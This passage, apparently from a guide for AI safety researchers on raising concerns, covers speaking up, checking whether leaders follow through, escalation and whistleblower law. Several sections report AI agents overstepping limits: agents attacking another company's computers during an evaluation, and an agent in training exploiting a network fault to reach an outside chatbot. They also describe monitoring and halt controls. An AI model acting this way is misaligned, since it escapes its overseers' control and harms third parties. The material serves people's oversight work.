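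Page's request for pictures was the first of three. According to the account Spaceflight Now reproduced, the accident board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. When Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about the requests, she asked other managers who had a requirement for the pictures, but she did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. None of the managers claimed a requirement, and NASA called the request off.

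Rodney Rocha, who helped lead that analysis, had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers saw it as useful to engineers rather than necessary for the flight. After the refusal he drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

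To get the pictures, the engineers had to show a "mandatory" need for them, which meant showing that the damage was probably serious. But they needed the pictures to find that out. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board saw the same reversal as in Challenger, in that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, rather than that it was safe. Its *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) adds that the programme's safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support", even when they had the tools for a fuller assessment.

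Rocha might have done better with one sentence to Ham: "We can't tell whether Columbia can land safely without pictures of the wing, and I need you to request them today." That sentence is easy to write in hindsight, and pictures wouldn't necessarily have saved the crew, although the board thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue them.

### Who has to prove what

Who has the burden of proof matters mainly when the evidence is unclear. It then determines both the outcome and whether anyone wants more evidence. Suppose a company has 100 models awaiting release, ten of them dangerous. A test correctly identifies half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, and is inconclusive for the rest.

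| Rule | Test run? | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless someone shows it is unsafe | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Release unless someone shows it is unsafe | No | 10 | 0 |
| Hold until someone shows it is safe | Yes | 0 | 45 |
| Hold until someone shows it is safe | No | 0 | 90 |

With the test, the stricter rule prevents five dangerous releases but causes 45 needless delays, so it is worth having only if a dangerous release is more than nine times as bad as a needless delay. A dangerous release seems easily that bad if the model might help someone make a biological weapon, but it may not be if the model might give bad tax advice.

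The two rules also create opposite incentives for a manager who wants to release on time. The manager gains by skipping the test if the researcher has to show danger, but will look for a second evaluator if the company has to show safety.

No test can show that an AI model is entirely safe, so a company that took the stricter rule literally would never release anything. A written requirement is a workable compromise because somebody has already decided what evidence is enough. On the night before Challenger's launch, nobody knew whether the seal would fail, but the engineers could check whether the joint had been qualified for the launch temperature. Robert Ebeling, the Thiokol manager who called the engineers together, said they were "way below what we qualified for". Similarly, NASA couldn't tell from film whether the foam had broken Columbia's wing, but the shuttle's design requirements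 ruled out any debris strikes.

An executive may ask the late-test researcher, "Can you show me that this model is dangerous?" The researcher can't, and arguing otherwise will put them in the same position as Lund. A better reply is, "No. We haven't run the test that would tell us. We committed to an assessment before release, so what do we have that meets that commitment?" If the executive points to the automated tests, they can discuss whether those satisfy the approved plan, which is a much narrower question than whether the model is dangerous.

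A safety requirement does little good if managers can waive it without telling the people who make the final decision. After a seal failed on a 1985 flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last flight, and the senior managers responsible for that launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. When someone says that a requirement doesn't apply this time, the researcher should ask who approved the exception and whether the person making the release decision has seen it.

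### Scripts for speaking up

In 2005 Elaine Bromiley, a healthy British woman, went into hospital for routine surgery. After she was anaesthetised, her doctors couldn't get a tube into her windpipe and kept trying while her oxygen level stayed dangerously low. A nurse fetched the equipment for opening an airway through the neck and told the doctors it was available. They continued trying to insert the tube, and Bromiley later died. Some of the nurses said afterwards that they had known what needed to happen but hadn't known how to say it.

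Hospitals now teach scripts for this situation. The WFSA's *Patient Safety*, a tutorial for anaesthetists, recommends teaching team members ways to speak up. One script is PACE, which the former airline pilot Robert Besco devised for copilots. The speaker starts with a question and becomes more forceful each time the listener fails to respond. The wording below is invented.

| Step | In the operating theatre | For the late biology test |
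|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Have you seen that her oxygen is still below 50%?" | "Has anyone moved the second evaluator for tomorrow?" |
| Alert | "I'm worried she'll have brain damage if we keep trying the tube." | "If they don't start tomorrow, we can't finish the approved test by 3 May." |
| Challenge | "We need to stop and open an airway through her neck." | "We need to move the evaluator today or move the release. Which will you choose?" |
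| Emergency | "Stop. I'm calling the surgeon in to do it now." | "I can't record the assessment as complete, and I'm telling the safety officer today." |

With the four steps, a nervous speaker who is ignored knows what to do next and has permission to continue. The listener can also correct a mistaken speaker early, while the speaker is still only asking a question. In a real emergency the speaker should start at the third or fourth step, because working politely through all four could delay the patient's care by a critical minute.

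Teaching people to speak up may not make them do it. Raemer, Kolbe, Minehart and colleagues (2015) ran a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthesiologists from five Boston institutions. All went through a simulated operation in which a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each gave them a reason to object. Thirty-five took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up beforehand, and the other 36 took it afterwards. The workshop made no statistically significant difference in any of the three situations. The abstract of *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* concludes that education alone was ineffective.

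With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The participants were also experienced doctors, and 50 minutes may not be enough to change their habits. Training has done better with residents, who are still learning. Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart report that instruction improved how residents spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. An observational study of 31 anaesthesia teams, summarised in ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012), found better technical performance in teams that used such techniques, but good teams may simply be more likely to use them. Reviews of speaking-up programmes published in 2020 and 2021 found mixed results, mostly from small studies.

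The Boston doctors' explanations suggest why a script isn't enough. The hurdles they mentioned most often included uncertainty about the issue, respect for the other person's experience and fear of repercussions, and a script does little about any of these. The doctors also said it helped to have a script, to be certain of the consequences and to get a second opinion. A researcher can get the second opinion before the meeting.

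Training the listener may matter as much. In 2009, a plane crashed after the first officer didn't press the captain to abandon an approach. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that US accident investigators then called for exercises that teach first officers to be assertive and captains to support them. Noort and colleagues studied cockpit transcripts and found that crews listened better after airlines began teamwork training in the early 1980s, but raised hazards less often, perhaps because they had less need to repeat themselves. But much else about flying changed over those decades, and listening improved only at airlines from countries with relatively flat hierarchies.

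### Urgency at an AI company

A warning that would settle the matter in a cockpit may start an argument at an AI company. A captain who abandons a landing loses a few minutes and, if the first officer is right, saves both their lives. An executive who delays a model may lose customers to a rival, and the people at risk are mostly strangers. Both pilots can also look at the same altimeter, whereas two competent researchers can read the same evaluation and disagree about whether it shows anything dangerous.

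This makes it more important for the researcher to be plain about the uncertainty as well as the request. "The automated tests did not rule out the capability, and nobody has run the expert test" is more exact than "away from goodness", and harder to dismiss than a confident prediction that the model is dangerous. The researcher should also say what result would settle the worry. Speakers in the flights studied by Pandolfo and colleagues were occasionally wrong, and if the researcher is wrong, a colleague who knows what result to look for can find the mistake quickly.

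AI companies usually have more time than flight crews, and a researcher's language should reflect that. If the evaluators miss Thursday and start on Monday 12 April, the company can still finish the biology test and release on 5 May, two days late. But nobody can fully undo a public release on 3 May without the result, so the researcher should save the most forceful language for that risk. A researcher who treats every missed date as an emergency will have no stronger way to warn leaders on 30 April.

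Some AI incidents do develop as fast as cockpit emergencies. An employee who notices that agents in an evaluation have begun attacking another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, should say "Stop the run now" rather than hint or wait to write a memo. Even the most junior person watching should say it, because the harm from a delay could far outweigh the computing time lost to an unnecessary stop. This works only if the company has already decided who may stop a run and told the people on duty that nobody needs to prove harm first.

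## Checking whether leaders have acted

Suppose the executive answers the late-test memo on Wednesday afternoon with "Completely agree, we need to get this done." The researcher may be relieved, but the second evaluator is still working on the image model, and nobody has spoken to that model's manager. If nothing changes by Thursday morning, the test will start late even though the executive agreed with the memo.

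Voice researchers have often failed to separate agreement from action. Nieberle and Fladerer examined the questionnaire most often used to measure endorsement, published by Burris in 2012. Managers rate whether they agree with an employee's comments, whether the comments are valuable and should be implemented by the company, and how likely they are to support them in front of their own supervisors. A manager could give the top rating on every item and then change nothing. Nieberle and Fladerer suggest asking instead whether managers will do what implementation takes, advocate for it, and invest time and resources in it. Even then, managers would only be predicting their own behaviour. So when managers in an experiment give higher endorsement ratings to one way of speaking up, it may mean only that they liked the idea.

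### From hearing to verification

A concern can stall at any of six stages.

Leaders have heard a safety concern when they can state the problem correctly in their own words. They have endorsed it when they say it deserves support. They have made a decision when someone with the authority to do so has chosen a specific action, and a dated record lists the action, the deadline and the person responsible. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the group's support is only an endorsement.

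Leaders have provided resources for an action when they have moved people, money or computing time to it, usually from another project. Staff have carried it out when they have finished the work as specified and can show the records. The action is verified when someone who didn't do the work, and doesn't gain from calling it finished, has compared those records with what leaders decided.

| Stage | Evidence in the late-test case |
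|---|---|
| Heard | The executive writes that the approved biology test hasn't started and that the release is on 3 May |
| Endorsed | The executive says the test should finish before the release |
| Decided | By Wednesday 7 April, the executive chooses in writing to move the second evaluator or to move the release to 12 May |
| Resourced | On Thursday 8 April, if the executive chose the first option, both evaluators are at work on the test and the image model has a new schedule |
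| Carried out | By 28 April, the session records show all the tasks in the approved plan |
| Verified | By 30 April, a reviewer from outside the testing team confirms that the records match the plan, and the person approving the release has read the results |

Resourcing is usually the most useful stage to check, because it happens early and requires the leader to give something up. On Thursday morning the researcher can ask the second evaluator what they are working on. If it is the image model, a Monday start would delay the release by only two days, compared with three weeks if nobody asks until 28 April.

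The researcher can also turn a vague agreement into a record by replying, "Thanks. I've noted that both evaluators start tomorrow and that you'll tell the image model's manager today. Please correct me if that's wrong." This is easier for a busy executive than filling in a form, and it exposes misunderstandings while there is time to fix them. If the executive doesn't reply, though, the record shows only what the researcher understood.

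### Responses that lead nowhere

Managers sometimes ask for views after they have made up their minds. Researchers called this "pseudo voice" in a 2012 study of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation. They asked employees how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, whether their manager used what they said, and how often they spoke up. Employees with more opportunity spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their input. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams.

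The survey covered one organisation at one point in time, so it can't show that hollow consultation silenced anyone. The link could also run the other way, because people who rarely speak up have fewer chances to see a manager use their ideas. The researchers also asked 14 managers the same questions. The managers rated their own disregard for employees' ideas higher than employees did, at 2.5 against 2.1 on a seven-point scale. The researchers concluded that managers deceived employees more often than employees realised, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a small gap between two low ratings.

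A researcher invited to a consultation can ask beforehand what is still undecided. If the date, the staffing and the list of tests are all fixed, the meeting is unlikely to change anything.

Complaint systems can fail in a similar way. Karen Harlos interviewed people about injustice at work for a 2001 study and described the "deaf-ear syndrome", in which an organisation doesn't respond to complaints. She found that a failed complaint channel could leave people more frustrated than before, because it had raised their hopes. They would plausibly be less willing to complain again, though interviews can't show how common this is.

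A concern may get no response because it got lost among everything else the organisation is dealing with, or because managers heard it and discounted it. Psych Safety's *Voices Unheard* summarises a classification by Wilkinson and colleagues that includes both cases and calls the second a "deaf ear". The example of a deaf ear is Bundaberg hospital in Australia, where managers demanded a great deal of evidence. If the memo got lost, sending it again may help. If the executive has read and discounted it, the researcher should ask what evidence would be enough, and whether anyone could get it before the release.

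Promises without an owner or a date are harder to challenge because nobody has refused anything. *When Companies Pretend To Listen* (Gaskell, 2025) describes research by Holm, Fong and Anteby on puppeteers who tried to unionise at Disneyland. The researchers call listening without follow-through "voice veneer". By the time the contract expired in 2020, Disneyland had largely stopped putting on puppet shows, which left the puppeteers' efforts unresolved. A promise to "look into" the biology test could lapse in the same way on 3 May.

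An executive may also say, "Great point, can you take this on?" Nieberle and Fladerer cite research in which employees whose managers handed the work back to them felt overloaded, regretted speaking up and spoke up less afterwards. Accepting makes sense if the executive also lets the researcher reassign the second evaluator, because otherwise the researcher becomes responsible for a test they can't staff.

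The most subtle hollow response is to redefine the requirement so that the company already meets it. The executive might count the automated tests as the whole assessment. The researcher can compare the February and April definitions and ask who approved the change and whether the automated tests could detect the same danger.

### When leaders refuse

An executive can take a concern seriously and still refuse the request. They may know that an outside laboratory has already run an equivalent test under a confidentiality agreement. Or the image model may be about to reach millions of people with a known flaw, so its evaluator is needed more urgently there. A researcher who sees one team's risks closely can't easily rank them against other teams' risks, and may also be wrong about how much the test would reveal.

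Leaders owe the researcher an explanation, even when they disagree. A useful explanation gives the decision, the main reason for it and what would change it. If the reason is confidential, the executive can say so and let someone who knows the reason, and whom the researcher trusts, confirm that it exists.

Explanations also affect whether people speak up again. In one study that Nieberle and Fladerer review, employees whose managers had turned down their ideas were more likely to raise others only if the managers had explained the refusal sensitively. This gives managers a good reason to explain refusals, but employees' willingness to speak up again doesn't help a researcher judge the decision, since a sensitive explanation of a bad decision might have the same effect.

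An explanation is enough when the leader has discretion over the decision. If the safety framework requires the test, the executive also has to use whatever procedure the framework provides for exceptions or amendments, even if the reason is good.

Leaders sometimes act on a concern and forget to tell anyone. The Dutch researchers suggest that employees are especially likely to suspect pseudo voice when managers don't report how they used the input. A researcher who has raised a concern should ask what happened before concluding that the response was insincere.

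### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period. Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run models.

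People could interpret the figure in several ways. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise, and then uses 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years.

| What the promise might mean | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original 100 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 | 15 | 20 |
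| 20% of the original 100 units every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of whatever the company uses each year | 20 | 160 | 300 |

"Secured to date" fits the first two readings best. A team that expected the last one would be waiting for 15 times as much.

Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He didn't say how much compute the team had received. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, even though its total allocation never came close to 20%. These sources also said the company had never made clear how to calculate the 20%, or whether the team would receive it evenly over time or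 mostly in the final year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then published a longer defence of OpenAI's approach to safety but gave no figure for the team's compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

That summer, US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise. Altman wrote in August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This could have meant more compute, because he no longer limited the promise to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But OpenAI could now count its existing safety work towards the 20%, whereas the 2023 announcement had described the team's work as additional to it.

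It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the original promise. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but there were several and their account fits Leike's. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI had until July 2027 to deliver, but it could hardly give compute to a team it had disbanded. OpenAI had made its decision publicly but, by these accounts, never provided all the resources needed to carry it out.

Clearer terms would have settled much of this early. OpenAI could have promised the team a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter from a stated date, listed the work that counted, and had a named executive report actual use to the board. If any reduction had required the board's approval, a product team that needed chips couldn't have quietly taken them. After the first quarter, Leike could have compared the chip-hours used with the chip-hours promised instead of arguing over each request.

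### Commitments that people can check

Another 20% figure from OpenAI shows how much the denominator matters. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out stronger monitoring of its models. The company put the compute needed at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say what share of its total compute was monitored, so outsiders can't work out how much of its compute OpenAI uses for monitoring.

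On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which includes commitments that someone with the right access could test. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a central system OpenAI has built called Control Room. It stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, even if the researchers who wrote the job didn't include a way to stop it. If Control Room fails, frontier models' output in research jobs stops too. An inspector could order a halt and time it, then switch Control Room off and check whether frontier models' output stops.

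The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, however, and most of the delay can come before that order. On 20 September an agent in training used a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have made little difference. 日本時事新聞 reports that jobs now stop automatically when the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, which should shorten the delay for that kind of failure. For other kinds, an employee should ask how much time passed in the latest drill between the model's first forbidden action and the stop.

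OpenAI has set deadlines for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case. The company says it will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security duties can delay the details. OpenAI decides which category each case falls into, so it could disclose an awkward case slowly without breaking its own rule.

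| OpenAI's commitment | What an outsider can check | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order | Only that OpenAI has published the figure | Timings from drills and real incidents |
| Disclose incidents within six or 12 business days | The reports and their publication dates | When staff flagged each case, which track it took, and what the company decided not to publish |
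| Monitor all use of frontier models in research | Incidents that OpenAI says its monitoring caught | Whether any jobs ran without monitoring |
| Have outsiders test the most capable models before release | The published results, and whether the testers confirm their part | How much access the testers had, and whether their findings changed anything |

Outside investigators can sometimes get that access. METR and Redwood Research each published its own report on the July attack on Hugging Face. But an investigation of one incident can't show whether the company keeps its commitments day to day. Checking that would take regular audits or staff who are free to report what they see.

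## When leaders do not act: escalation, outside reports and resignation

Suppose it is now Thursday 8 April. The executive hasn't answered the late-test memo, and the second evaluator is still working on the image model. The researcher has seven main options, listed roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Option | What it can achieve | What it costs | What it closes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request with new evidence | An executive who was busy or misinformed can act without embarrassment | A few days | Very little, unless the release date passes |
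| Go above the manager | Reaches someone who can overrule the decision | Some of the manager's trust | A private settlement with the manager |
| File a non-compliance report or use an anonymous channel | Puts the concern on record and obliges someone to look into it | Time, and perhaps anonymity if few people knew | Informal handling |
| Write to the board or its safety committee | Can delay a release | Goodwill among executives | The chance for executives to fix it themselves |
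| Report to a regulator | Can lead to an investigation or a fine | Legal fees, months of waiting and possibly a career | Control over what happens next |
| Speak publicly | Reaches lawmakers, customers and other staff | Often the job, and possibly a lawsuit | Most ways back to a trusted role inside |
| Leave | Ends the researcher's own part in the work | Pay, unvested equity and access to the models | Influence from inside, and new evidence |

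Employees don't have to try these options in order. California and EU law both let them go to the authorities without first telling the company, and someone who sees a model attacking a hospital's network shouldn't spend a week writing a second memo first. But the milder options usually have fewer downsides and leave the others available, whereas a researcher who goes to a newspaper first can't easily return to talking privately with the executive.

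This description of the law is general information, not legal advice. Anyone considering an outside report should first consult their own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company. It is best to do so before copying any documents, since taking files can give an employer a separate reason for dismissal.

### Going above the manager

The test can no longer finish in time for a launch on 3 May, so the researcher has reason to write again on Thursday. The message could read: "We have missed the start date for the biology test. If both evaluators start on Monday, we can release on 5 May. Could you decide by noon tomorrow? If we still disagree then, I'd like us to take it to the chief executive together."

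Jeffrey Kassing, who studies dissent at work, calls going over or around the boss "circumvention". In *Breaking the Chain of Command* (2009), employees said they had done it because their bosses had failed to act, performed badly or behaved improperly. In *Going Around the Boss* (2007), he found that circumvention usually damaged the employee's relationship with the boss to some degree, but some relationships were unharmed and a few improved. Kassing heard only the employees' side, and people who have gone over a boss's head have a reason to remember that boss unfavourably.

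In another study by Kassing, from 2005, employees judged presenting facts and proposing solutions to be the most competent ways to dissent, and threatening to resign the least competent. The company also has to believe a threat to resign for it to work, and it can work only once.

Proposing a joint meeting probably limits the damage, because the executive gets to present their own reasons and doesn't learn about the complaint from a superior. A joint meeting is a bad idea if the concern is about the executive's honesty, or if the researcher has good reason to expect punishment before the meeting.

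### Formal channels inside the company

Several AI companies' safety frameworks let staff report that the company isn't following them. In the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, Anthropic committed to let staff notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to send reports about that officer's conduct to the board. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets any employee report suspected violations under the company's Raising Concerns Policy and commits the company to investigate them. Each company has since revised its policy or is rewriting it, so staff should check that these clauses are still there.

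California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have a process through which certain employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell the board every quarter about the reports and its responses. If an employee accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to include that person in the quarterly updates.

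These updates would come too late for the biology test. If the researcher files a report on 8 April, the first update may not arrive until 8 May, five days after the planned launch, and the directors may not see the report before the end of June. The researcher should file the report for the record and separately tell the responsible officer that the decision is due this week.

Anonymity gives this researcher little protection. If three people knew that the test hadn't started, a manager guessing at random would have a one-in-three chance of naming the reporter, and the guess is easier because one of the three signed a memo about it on Monday. An anonymous report makes more sense for something that dozens of people could have seen. Even then, investigators have a harder time asking follow-up questions, unless the system lets them exchange messages with the reporter.

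The best evidence that such channels do some good comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained records from a company that runs reporting hotlines for more than 900 US public companies. Companies with one standard deviation more employee reports had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over the next three years.

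The study doesn't show that reports prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. But it is evidence against the common assumption that many reports mean a company is in trouble. If an AI company's channel received no reports in a year of serious incidents, its leaders should ask why. However, the study covered all kinds of complaints, many of them about colleagues' treatment of one another, and lawsuits are a poor measure of dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone.

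A board can do more than a hotline because it can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Directors know much less about the tests than the staff do, so a letter to them should fit on a page and cover what they can decide, by when, and how the executives have replied. Executives will probably find out about the letter, and directors who receive such letters every month will stop reading them closely. Letters to the board are therefore best saved for a broken commitment or a danger that executives have refused to examine.

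### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

Most company reporting channels are designed for reporting misconduct, so they are poorly suited to honest disagreements about risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had separate procedures for such disagreements among its own staff.

An employee who disagrees with a document that managers haven't yet signed can file a "non-concurrence". The employee writes down the objection, a manager answers in writing, and both texts go with the document to whoever makes the final decision. To challenge a position that the agency has already adopted, the employee can submit a "differing professional opinion". A small panel of people who haven't worked on the matter reviews the opinion, and the employee can propose names for one of the seats. A senior manager decides based on the panel's report and explains the decision in writing. The employee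 can appeal, and can ask the agency to publish the file.

Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures, filing a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and he wanted it shut until its owner showed that the equipment would survive. The plant kept running while the agency considered his view, which it rejected in 2014, including on appeal, because it concluded that the plant could withstand the shaking.

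Peck lost, but people outside his chain of command reviewed his case, and after more than a year he got a written answer that outsiders could later criticise. Some employees who used these procedures have told the agency that doing so hurt their careers, so people can still be afraid to disagree even when they have a formal right to.

AI companies could copy the non-concurrence more easily than the panel, because a non-concurrence takes days and happens before the decision. In the late-test case, the researcher would attach half a page to the release file, and the executive would have to answer it before approving the launch. Slow reviews work for the nuclear agency because a plant changes little from year to year, but a panel that took four months to review an AI model might finish after the company had replaced it.

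### How often people suffer for reporting

Estimates of retaliation vary widely, mostly because researchers studied different groups of people. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud and were named in the public record, 82% said that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties.

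The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which oversees the federal civil service, surveyed government employees in 2010. Among those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report, about a third said they had faced reprisals or threats of reprisal. Federal staff have more job protection than most workers, and their reports covered much smaller matters than a fraud that could ruin a company, whereas the employees in the fraud study were at the centre of scandals. Both figures rely on the employees' own accounts.

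A researcher who asks for a late test is unlikely to face an 82% risk. The figure is more relevant to someone who accuses a well-known company of breaking the law shortly before it sells shares to the public.

Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*. They concluded that the setting might predict retaliation better than anything about the whistleblower. They also found that personal characteristics and circumstances were more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they did. This is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask AI staff what they would do.

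Workers who raise concerns are more often ignored than fired. Public Concern at Work, a British charity that runs an advice line for whistleblowers, analysed 1,000 of its cases with the University of Greenwich for *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (2013). Of the callers, 74% said nothing had been done about the wrongdoing, and 15% had lost their jobs. People whose managers listened had less reason to call, so both figures are probably lower among all workers who raise concerns.

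### Reporting to a regulator

Under California law, what an employee can safely report depends partly on their job. According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53. This includes reporting a company that doesn't follow its legal framework, hides a critical safety incident or makes misleading statements about its safety practices. Employees can report to a government agency, or to someone inside the company who has authority over them or can correct the problem.

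If the company hasn't broken any law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

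Nobody yet knows how broad the term "covered employee" is. It might include most of a company's security staff, or only a few people who work on catastrophic risk. The law does not cover outside evaluation firms or contractors, although companies often hire contractors to test models.

SB 53 also sets a lower standard of belief for using the anonymous channel than for protection from retaliation. To use the channel, a covered employee needs only "good faith", which roughly means an honest belief. To claim protection from retaliation, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a danger or a violation, so the belief must also have a sensible basis. An employee whose belief is honest but lacks that basis can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the Act if they are identified and fired.

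For the late biology test, the two standards could plausibly work out as follows, assuming that the company's legal framework requires the test.

| What the researcher knows | Anonymous channel | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| The test hasn't started and nobody knows what it would show | Open to a covered employee who honestly believes there is a serious danger | Doubtful, because no clause is broken yet and there is little evidence of a specific danger |
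| Early sessions show the model giving expert help with a weapon | Open to a covered employee | Probably available to a covered employee |
| The company has released the model without the test | Probably open to any employee | Probably available to any employee |

The researcher may therefore have the least protection when a warning could do the most good. In the first case, citing the clause and the dates is safer than claiming that the model is dangerous. It is also safer to get legal advice before saying more outside the company.

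An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state can also fine the company up to $10,000. A company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes, so a lawsuit is a far greater threat, especially if the employee has lost valuable equity.

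It is less clear what the authorities would do with a warning. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if nobody has broken the law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Officials have a clearer basis for acting on a report that a company has breached its framework than on a report that a model is dangerous.

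The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader in several ways. It covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders, people who help a whistleblower, and relatives who might face retaliation at work. Protection for relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. California's general whistleblower law forbids employers from retaliating against an employee because a family member reported a violation of the law, but SB 53's own protections don't extend to family members. Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and can go straight to the authorities. The authorities normally have seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

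The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Staff in a company's European offices have the clearest claim to legal protection if they use it. European law may not prevent the company from dismissing an engineer in California who does the same.

New York City may go further and give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. The City Council was considering this proposal after a hearing on 5 October (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that whistleblowers deserve to be "protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The US Chamber of Commerce objected in its testimony that rewards on top of civil penalties, private lawsuits and possible criminal penalties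 would create "substantial litigation risk and uncertainty" (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

Rewards seem to bring out more reports. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. And if a company is doing something dangerous but legal, which is the situation that worries many AI researchers most, there is no fine to share.

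### Speaking publicly

Legal protection is weakest for people who go to the press or post online. California's whistleblower provisions don't list journalists among the recipients of protected reports. The EU Directive protects public disclosure only in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time, the public is in imminent danger, or an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

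What the speaker reveals therefore matters. A former employee can usually say "I think this company is moving too fast" without disclosing a secret, because it is an opinion. "The company released this model without its biology test" may be far more useful to the public, but it may also breach a confidentiality agreement. A person with that kind of information should ask a lawyer whether they can report it to a regulator before making it public.

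Publicity also makes it harder for leaders to give way. An executive who might have moved the second evaluator after a private complaint may refuse if doing so would look like giving in to a newspaper. Speaking publicly makes more sense when the company has already refused, or when the concern is about a whole industry that no single executive can fix.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni worked on keeping AI models' reasoning readable enough for people to monitor, and was discussing commitments on this with other companies. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that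 a system is safe.

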